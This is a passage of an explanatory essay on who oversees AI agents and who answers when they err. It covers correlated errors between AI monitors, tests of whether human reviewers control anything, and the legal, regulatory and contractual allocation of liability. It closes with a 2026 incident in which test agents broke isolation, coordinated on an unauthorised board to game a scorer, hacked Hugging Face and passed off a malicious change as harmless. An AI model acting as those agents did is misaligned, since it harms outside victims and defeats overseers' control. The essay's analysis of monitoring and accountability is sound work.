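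Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this kind of overlap. They started from an existing score, which compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both monitors are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two monitors that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of cases by chance. The correlated pair above matches on 92%, because both are right on 86% and both wrong on 6%. Their score is therefore $(0.92-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.56, where 0 means independence. Goel and colleagues refined the score so that it doesn't count two different wrong answers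 as agreement and reflects how confident each model was.

They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

The bias extended beyond model families. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to give similar answers. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

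Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give a baseline for the 60% agreement on wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite. Random guessing would have produced 33% agreement on that public leaderboard. On another, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for guessing. Unlike the 60% in the monitoring example, this 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail. The insurer needs to know how often the second fails when the first does. Two monitors that can only approve or block always agree when both are wrong about the same action, because there is only one wrong choice.

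Kim and colleagues also tested the usual advice to buy the second model from a different company. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models agreed more often even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So the insurer should probably still switch, but it shouldn't expect the new monitor to catch everything the old one missed.

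Shared errors can also hurt the people the agents make decisions about. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Similarly, if one agent refuses a policyholder's valid claim, a different agent might also refuse it on appeal.

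More recent work measures judges' errors directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated judges gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

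If the correlation $\rho$ stays at 0.21, 100 judges are worth only about 4.6 independent ones. Adding more monitors of the same kind soon adds almost no benefit, although the cost keeps rising.

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 2.9% of harmful actions get past both. That is much worse than 1% but much better than 6%, so the second monitor would still be useful. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers, so the insurer might get less benefit from buying two of the best models available.

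Adding a different kind of AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge, called decision models, on tasks that human raters had scored. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and more expensive versions did no better. Shared training might explain this, but so might unclear scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters. If the insurer's policy wording is ambiguous, writing a clearer exclusion may help more than adding a second model.

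Human reviewers may not be an independent check on a monitoring agent. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those 116. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the monitor missed were also harder for people to recognise. Showing every command to both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

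### Giving reviewers a chance

These measurements can help an organisation set up the load limits, planted errors and rollback powers that Reid and colleagues recommend.

A load limit works only if an organization changes something else when reviewers reach it. If the insurer's limit is 50 items each and eight people are on duty, they can review 400 of the 2,000 flagged actions. The insurer must then let the other 1,600 wait, hire more people, or raise the threshold for flagging. Raising the threshold is the cheapest option and the easiest to hide, because the queue gets shorter even though the monitor misses more.

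The insurer could also choose more carefully which steps people review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its public interface were irreversible, though its own model classified them. If that share held at the insurer, 96 of its 12,000 daily steps would need a person's approval before they took effect, and two reviewers could handle them within the limit of 50 each. In practice the share would be higher, because each of the insurer's 600 daily claims can end in a payment. The insurer could roll back many of the other mistakes if someone noticed them in time.

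Claude Code's auto mode has a rule of this kind. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and if no user is present the process ends. That user may be the same person who clicked through the earlier requests. But a request after three blocks is rare and comes with a reason, so the user may give it the sort of attention that users give to plans.

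Passi and Singh want deployers to decide in advance who may halt an agent, cancel its credentials, demand a re-run or contest a result, and to give those people time to do so. They also want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. At the insurer, a clerk could click on "approved" and see the policy wording next to the agent's conclusion that the exclusion covered only the pipe. She might then find the misreading in one minute instead of eight.

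### How to test whether an overseer has control

The planted claims that would keep a vendor honest can also show whether a named overseer controls anything. The insurer would compare how often the clerk stops invalid plants with how often she stops valid ones that look suspicious:

$$D=P(\text{stops the claim}\mid\text{invalid})-P(\text{stops the claim}\mid\text{valid})$$

The subtraction is necessary because a clerk who rejects one claim in ten at random will catch 10% of the invalid ones. She will also reject 10% of the valid ones, so her $D$ is zero. If she instead rejects 80% of the invalid claims and 5% of the valid ones, her $D$ is 75 percentage points.

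The test has to reproduce her real conditions, with the usual number of claims, the monitoring agents' verdicts on the screen, and planted cases both early and late in the day. It should also include cases where the authorisation is unclear, since auto mode failed most often on those. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently with 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage is not.

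Measuring a single clerk's catch rate takes a fair number of planted invalid claims. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 71% to 87%. At 50 claims a day with one in ten planted, she would see 100 planted claims in a month. But seeing invalid claims that often may make her more alert than she would be in ordinary work, so the insurer should treat the result as the best she is likely to do.

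A good score isn't enough if her refusals have no effect. The insurer should therefore record, for each refusal, whether the payment stopped, how long that took and whether anyone overruled her. It should also compare the results with and without her, a comparison that the figures for auto mode and the testers also allow. If the monitoring agents already stop nearly everything she would stop, she adds little protection, however skilled she is. If her $D$ is close to zero under normal conditions, naming her as the overseer makes her a moral crumple zone.

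The claims manager needs a different test, because she exercises control through the limit and the choice of vendor rather than through individual claims. She could lower the limit from $5,000 to $4,000 without warning and time how long every agent takes to apply it. She could also ask the vendor for a different base model and see whether it agrees. If the limit changes within minutes but the vendor refuses, she controls how much the agents can pay without her, but not how well anyone checks them, and it would be fair to hold her accountable only for the first.

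## Where law and contracts place responsibility

A court considering the $4,200 payment would probably care little about how much the claims manager controlled. She acted within the authority the insurer gave her, and an employer is generally responsible to outsiders for what its employees do at work. The dispute would be between the companies and the policyholder, and it would start from who lost money. In the original case, the insurer lost money and would want someone to reimburse it. If the assessment agent had instead refused a valid claim, the policyholder would have lost money and would seek it from the insurer.

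According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Courts must therefore apply rules they developed for employees, careless businesses and faulty goods.

### Agency law

Agency law applies when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm FKKS says it expects courts to borrow agency law's categories for AI. Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, so the $5,000 limit is evidence of what the insurer authorised. Authority can also be implied. If the claims manager noticed the system paying claims of $5,400 for months and did nothing, a court might find that she had allowed it. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe, and a policyholder who receives an approval through the insurer's own website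 has good reason to believe the insurer approved her claim.

A principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may also have ratified it. A claimant might do this if she kept the money after learning that her assistant had entered the wrong date for the leak.

Strictly speaking, software can't be an agent in law. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. This is worse for the insurer than if its software were a legal agent. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for their own purposes, but the insurer can't use that defense for a tool.

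In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes the case. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site.

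A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved one company and one chatbot. Still, its reasoning applies easily to a refused claim. The insurer could hardly avoid responsibility by telling the policyholder that its assessment agent had misread her policy.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, the vendor of software that employers used to screen applicants. The court allowed the claim on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was a company, so the ruling fits with the Restatement's view of software. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and federal discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents. A policyholder whose insurer refused her claim would need another legal basis for suing the insurer's vendor, which never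 promised her anything.

In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that these rules assume a single agent. Suppose that, during a job, the insurer's orchestrator finds an outside company's estimating agent, which then calls a third company's pricing agent. No human chose this combination, and the insurer may not know that the pricing agent exists. Srinivasan says this breaks the chain of authorisation, making it hard to identify a principal who authorised a harmful act.

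That seems too pessimistic about claims from outsiders. An employer can be liable for acts it never specifically authorised, and if software counts as an instrument, then the insurer used whatever its orchestrator called on. Srinivasan's worry applies better to claims between the companies. Under agency law, whoever appoints a subagent answers to the principal for its conduct. But that rule was made for people and firms that agree to act for one another, and these three companies might never have heard of each other.

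### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test, which is that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B<P\times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and $L$ is the size of the harm. The earlier $10 check cuts a 5% risk of losing $1,000 by 80%. It avoids $40 in losses on average, which is more than it costs, so a company that skips it is careless.

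The test is less helpful when there are two companies. Once one has checked, the remaining risk is 1%, or an average loss of $10. A second check of the same quality would prevent $8 of that loss but cost $10, so the second company can reasonably skip it. If each company relies on the other to check, neither does, and each has a respectable defence. A court would then have to decide which company was entitled to rely on the other.

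FKKS expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output and kept humans involved. It also expects the standard of care to rise as practice matures. Published measurements could make it rise faster. Now that Anthropic has reported how rarely its testers refused a dangerous command, a company will find it harder to argue that having a person click "approve" was an adequate safeguard.

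Product liability focuses on the product rather than on how carefully someone behaved. The insurer might argue that the monitoring agent's design was defective because using a different base model would have been safer and feasible. It might also argue that the vendor failed to warn it about the shared model. American courts have only begun to accept such claims about AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward.

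Neither route helps the insurer much with its $4,200 loss. Courts in most US states use negligence and product liability mainly to compensate people for injuries and damaged property. Under the economic loss rule, they usually tell a business that has only lost money to rely on its contract. The result would be different if the insurer's agents wrongly cancelled an emergency plumber and the water ruined a neighbour's ceiling.

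The neighbour would have trouble if several companies' agents had contributed. Srinivasan explains that the law on component parts assumes someone chose the parts in advance and assembled them. When an orchestrator picks other agents as it runs, its developer might count as the assembler of a product whose parts it never saw. The neighbour could instead sue all the companies together as joint wrongdoers, but then the court would need to know what each one contributed. Srinivasan thinks working that out is nearly impossible without records of what passed between the agents.

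She proposes requiring companies to log every handoff, identify each agent's developer in a standard way, and follow explicit rules for dividing liability. The logs would help, but Chen and colleagues found that AI investigators usually blame the wrong step even with full records, so courts would still need the liability rules.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law partly as a response to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the law's wording also covers agents.

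The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. The plaintiff still has to establish a claim under some other rule.

Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The law's wording seems to deny the defence to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. Neither the insurer nor the vendor could blame the agent, but each could blame the other, and the law doesn't specify how a court should divide the loss between them.

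Foreseeability may be the larger gap. An insurer that can't argue that its agent acted on its own can still make the similar argument that nobody could have predicted the misreading. That argument would be weak here, because misreading an exclusion is an obvious way for an assessment agent to fail. It would be stronger if the error came from an odd phrase in an email that no test had covered.

### Oversight duties in the EU and Singapore

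The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

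Both articles refer to natural persons, so a monitoring agent can help the human overseer but can't replace her. This settles part of the dispute for high-risk systems in the EU. Article 14 requires only that oversight match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting, so it doesn't require a person to read every decision. The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

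These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, they probably won't apply to the insurer, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of home insurance claims. A breach can lead to fines, but the two articles don't give anyone a right to compensation.

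The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them, and none can exclude that liability by contract.

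The neighbour with the ruined ceiling could claim under the directive, but nobody could use it to recover the $4,200. The directive compensates people rather than companies, so the insurer can't claim. The policyholder can't either, because a refused payment isn't an injury or damage to property or data.

Singapore launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, the first government framework aimed specifically at agentic systems, according to Srinivasan. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Organisations should also allocate duties among everyone involved, including outside suppliers, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action. This resembles what Artzt and deVadoss propose. The framework doesn't determine who pays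 for harm, although a court might one day use it as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Bills before the US Congress

American lawmakers have focused on hacking since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intent or knowledge, which Dickinson Wright points out is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The Act also lets victims sue only if they lost at least $5,000.

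On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. As MeriTalk describes the bill, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

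That summary refers to the agent's recklessness, but a court would struggle to say what it means for software to be reckless. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley refers instead to the recklessness of the companies that design agents and the users who deploy them, which is a much more familiar test.

The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. The White House prefers voluntary commitments that it calls "morally binding". Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed these as unenforceable because companies could simply stop honoring them.

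Two plaintiffs are testing existing law against OpenAI. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

Other bills would reach beyond hacking. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. The bill's text, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on developer and deployer liability. It also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which would matter a great deal for vendors' current contracts.

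Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would cover assistants like the claimant's, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) calls custodial user agents. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft would give their providers duties similar to a trustee's, which no contract could waive. A provider would have to keep records the user could review in real time, and couldn't pass authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If the final version keeps these rules, the claimant would at least be able to see what her assistant wrote on the form.

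### Whether an audit shifts liability

Some laws require companies to pay an outsider to check them. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, and bars auditors who sold them other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. A platform that gets a bad report has a month to say what it will change or explain why it won't. These rules address two of the complaints about embedded evaluators, that they may have other business with the company and that they have no power to make it act.

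Neither law moves the company's own liability to the auditor. The GUARD Act, a bill on children's use of chatbots, explicitly takes the same approach to outside age checks. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that a chatbot company could hire an outside firm to verify ages but would remain liable itself. An audit can still help a defendant. If the insurer had commissioned a competent test of its monitoring agent, it would have good evidence of reasonable care. Reasonable care is a defence to negligence, but not to a policyholder's claim under her policy.

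Auditors can also be liable. After a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, patients sued the German certifier that had approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 that the certifier's liability to patients depended on national law. Where that law allows such claims, injured people have a second company to sue, which is especially useful if the first has gone bankrupt.

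### Contracts that leave the customer responsible

Legislators are mostly trying to hold AI companies responsible for their agents, while many contracts shift responsibility towards customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated Commercial Terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright doesn't name the provider, but the description matches Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) quotes the clause, which also requires customers to "assume any and all risks associated with such AI features" and with the content those features produce.

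Those terms are not in force. Meta had planned to introduce them on 30 October and then on 20 November, but Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) reports that it has paused them without giving a new date. Meta's existing terms for AI-generated advertisements use the same phrase more narrowly, making an advertiser who uses or posts such content solely responsible for deciding whether it is correct and suitable for the public. The paused section would also have covered changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically. It is reasonable to hold an advertiser responsible for an advertisement she chose to publish, but much harder to justify doing so for a change she may not have known about.

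Meta's separate terms for business agents require businesses to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone brings a claim over a business's use of an agent. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp. Like Air Canada, the shop would be responsible to its customer for the mistake, and it might also have to pay for Meta's defence.

Banks are also making customers responsible for their AI agents. The Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna* describes Wells Fargo terms, set for 24 November 2026, under which the bank treats an AI agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its mandate. A customer who withdraws the agent's authority must tell the bank and keep proof. US payment law has long had a comparable rule for people. A customer who gives someone her card or password is generally responsible for their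 transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. But a person usually stops when told to, and Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the customer can prove she ordered the agent to stop and it carries on.

Citi's new terms make customers bear the loss even if someone hacks their AI tool, but the terms don't apply to Citi's own agents. Retailers and software companies have adopted comparable rules. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target treats purchases by an authorised shopping agent as the customer's own, though customers can still return the goods. The software company Vercel (2026) holds customers responsible for the actions of any outside tool they enable on its marketplace.

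The insurer would negotiate its contract with a vendor instead of accepting standard terms, but the contract might not protect it much better. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which covers English law, explains that a supplier typically promises to use reasonable care and skill or to follow good industry practice. These promises concern how the supplier develops the agent, so the supplier can keep them even if the agent is wrong. The insurer's best argument would be that good industry practice includes documenting known limitations, and that the vendor never mentioned the shared base model.

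FKKS also expects vendors to make human oversight a condition of their contracts. If the insurer's contract required a person to review every payment, the insurer would breach it whenever it automatically paid a claim under its $5,000 limit, and the vendor could refuse to pay for that reason alone. The insurer could add a clerk to satisfy the contract, but she wouldn't have time to read most of the claims properly.

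Contracts between companies don't bind consumers or regulators, and FKKS thinks courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that controlled the agent. Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, notes that a company selling agents can promise its customers specific duties even if its model provider promises nothing.

### Sharing the loss

One proposal is to make the party best placed to prevent a harm responsible for it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies this to agents that operate a user's account on someone else's platform. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, unsafe automation and missing logs. The platform would be responsible for careless security and for unfairly excluding certified agents, the user for fraudulent instructions, and an independent certifier for a grossly negligent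 review. High-risk providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before being certified.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't lead to a single liability rule. Their list also doesn't cover the mistake on the claim form, because the claimant didn't intend to mislead anyone, her assistant stayed within its authority, and an ambiguous date field isn't a security failure. The general principle works better here than the list, because it places responsibility on the insurer, which wrote the form. For the misread exclusion, the principle could place responsibility on either the insurer, which could have tested the monitoring agent on its own policy wording, or the vendor, which could have used a different model.

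Joint and several liability lets a court hold several companies liable for the same harm without having to choose one. Suppose a court finds that the neighbour's ruined ceiling, which cost $4,200 to repair, was 50% the insurer's fault, 30% the vendor's and 20% the model provider's. If each company pays only its own share, the neighbour collects $2,100, $1,260 and $840, and if the vendor is bankrupt, she loses $1,260. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $4,200 from the insurer. The insurer then has to recover the other companies' shares from them, and if the vendor is bankrupt, the insurer bears some or all of the vendor's share.

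This is better for the neighbour, since she didn't choose any of these companies. How well it prevents harm depends on how the companies divide the bill afterwards. The earlier $10 check is worthwhile only for a company that bears at least 25% of the loss, so the vendor has reason to run it but the model provider doesn't. As another option, Srinivasan suggests presuming that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give the neighbour an obvious company to sue, but the developer may have had no say over which monitoring agent the insurer bought.

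Compulsory insurance covers losses when the responsible company can't pay, as it does for drivers. It can also encourage prevention if the premium reflects the risk. If the vendor must insure the losses its monitoring agent fails to stop, at $4,200 per error, the error rates from the original example give an expected cost of $4.20 per claim when the two agents' errors are independent, but nearly $42 when they share a blind spot. An underwriter who asked about the base model could charge almost ten times as much for the second arrangement, which would give the vendor a strong reason to change it, whereas a flat premium would give it no reason to.

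Underwriters may be reluctant to offer such cover because a flaw in a popular base model could produce the same error at hundreds of companies at once, whereas car accidents are mostly independent. The law might have to cap the cover or have the state pay for the largest losses.

### Who would pay the $4,200

The insurer could first ask the policyholder to return the money. Courts often let a payer recover a mistaken payment, but many American courts refuse if the payer knew the facts and misunderstood only what it owed. The insurer's file showed a slow leak, and the mistake was about what the exclusion covered. The policyholder may also have spent the money on her floor.

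Suing the vendor over one $4,200 payment would cost more than the payment itself, so in practice the insurer would probably bear the loss unless the contract clearly said otherwise. If the agents wrongly approved six such claims a day, the insurer would lose $25,200 a day, and a lawsuit would make more sense.

| Rule | If the insurer wrongly pays | If the insurer wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The insurer, because it authorised the system to pay | The insurer, which owes the money under the policy |
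| Negligence and US product liability | Usually the insurer, because it suffered only a financial loss | The insurer, under the policy |
| AB 316 | No change | The insurer, which can't blame the AI |
| EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive | The insurer, because neither gives it a claim | The insurer, under the policy |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No change, because nobody hacked anything | No change |
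| Vendor contract with a "solely responsible" clause | The insurer | The insurer, which might also owe the vendor's legal costs |
| Vendor contract that accepts losses | The vendor, up to any cap | The insurer first, then the vendor up to any cap |
| Party best placed to prevent the harm | The vendor if it hid the shared model; otherwise probably both | The insurer first, then whichever company could have prevented the error |
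| Joint liability | The insurer bears its own share and recovers the rest from the others | Any liable company, which can then pursue the others |
| Compulsory insurance for the vendor | The vendor's underwriter, if the vendor is liable | The insurer first, then the vendor's underwriter if the vendor is liable |

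## Who had oversight and who answered in the agent incidents of 2026

The $4,200 payment is invented, but in 2026 real AI agents broke into computer systems, and one attacked a volunteer's reputation. The victims had no contract specifying who would answer for the agents. To judge whether anyone was accountable, we need to know who was supposed to oversee the agents, who first noticed the problem and how long that took, who accepted responsibility, and what consequences followed.

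### The breach of Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a round of tests with ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can exploit security flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. By 13 July the agents had run their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

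No person asked for the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents most often joined in to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were running OpenAI's tests on OpenAI's machines, so anyone who knows where the attack came from can easily identify OpenAI as the principal. Apparently nobody connected the attack to OpenAI for a week after it ended.

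OpenAI had people and software overseeing its tests. Its technical report, published on 26 August, describes a monitoring tool, on-call staff who investigated its alerts, leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. The report also describes several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.

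On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began two weeks later.

The shared service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified the board eight days before the second alert.

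Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. Unlike the insurer's clerk, who has 48 seconds for each claim, the June responders had time to investigate, and they correctly identified what the agents were doing. They seem to have lacked a rule for which findings required them to stop a run, and a way to make sure the people in charge heard about the board.

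OpenAI attributes the June decision to its on-call staff but doesn't identify who decided to resume testing on 7 July. Anyone looking for a person to blame will therefore find the on-call staff first, which is how Elish's moral crumple zones form. The on-call staff did make a poor decision, but they hadn't built the test environment, and other people had decided to run the agents without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

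Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged further unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. The following day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack only when they compared records. That was nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems and 23 days after the June alert.

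OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that did most of the damage. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is also building software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

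OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that Auto-review, its reviewer agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging for built-in supervision, but OpenAI was testing its own products and already knew what they needed to find. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the person who received it had made the same decision as in June.

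### Who investigated the supervisors

METR and Redwood Research examined the incident independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Greenblatt, one of the three, says they took no payment.

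OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The decision to let the June run continue was therefore outside the investigation's dates and its subject. METR and Redwood could confirm what the agents did in the week of the attack, but the public account of what the agents' human overseers did comes from OpenAI.

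Readers on the forum LessWrong raised this objection in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Some also doubted that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, but an investigator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to accept narrow terms, even if it reports honestly on what it is allowed to examine.

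One commenter notes that the investigators' AI analysis used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's expense, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The AI that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

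That reasoning treats agreement as authority, but none of those agents had permission to change Hugging Face's code, so their approval couldn't authorise it. An investigator using AI to trace the insurer's payment would need to watch for the same error, since the monitoring agent's pass might look like permission to pay.

The message board also gives little reason to rely on peer oversight. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but that didn't stop the others. Another, which had earlier helped to start the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people. Agents can evidently object to what their peers do, but nobody had given these agents the job of reporting it to a human.

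### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face hasn't sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A victim with a strong complaint may still decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, as the insurer would over $4,200.

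The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that wasn't attacked. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that the suit, filed on 29 September, accuses OpenAI of failing to control agents the company knew were running amok. The nonprofit wants a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI says the case has no basis.

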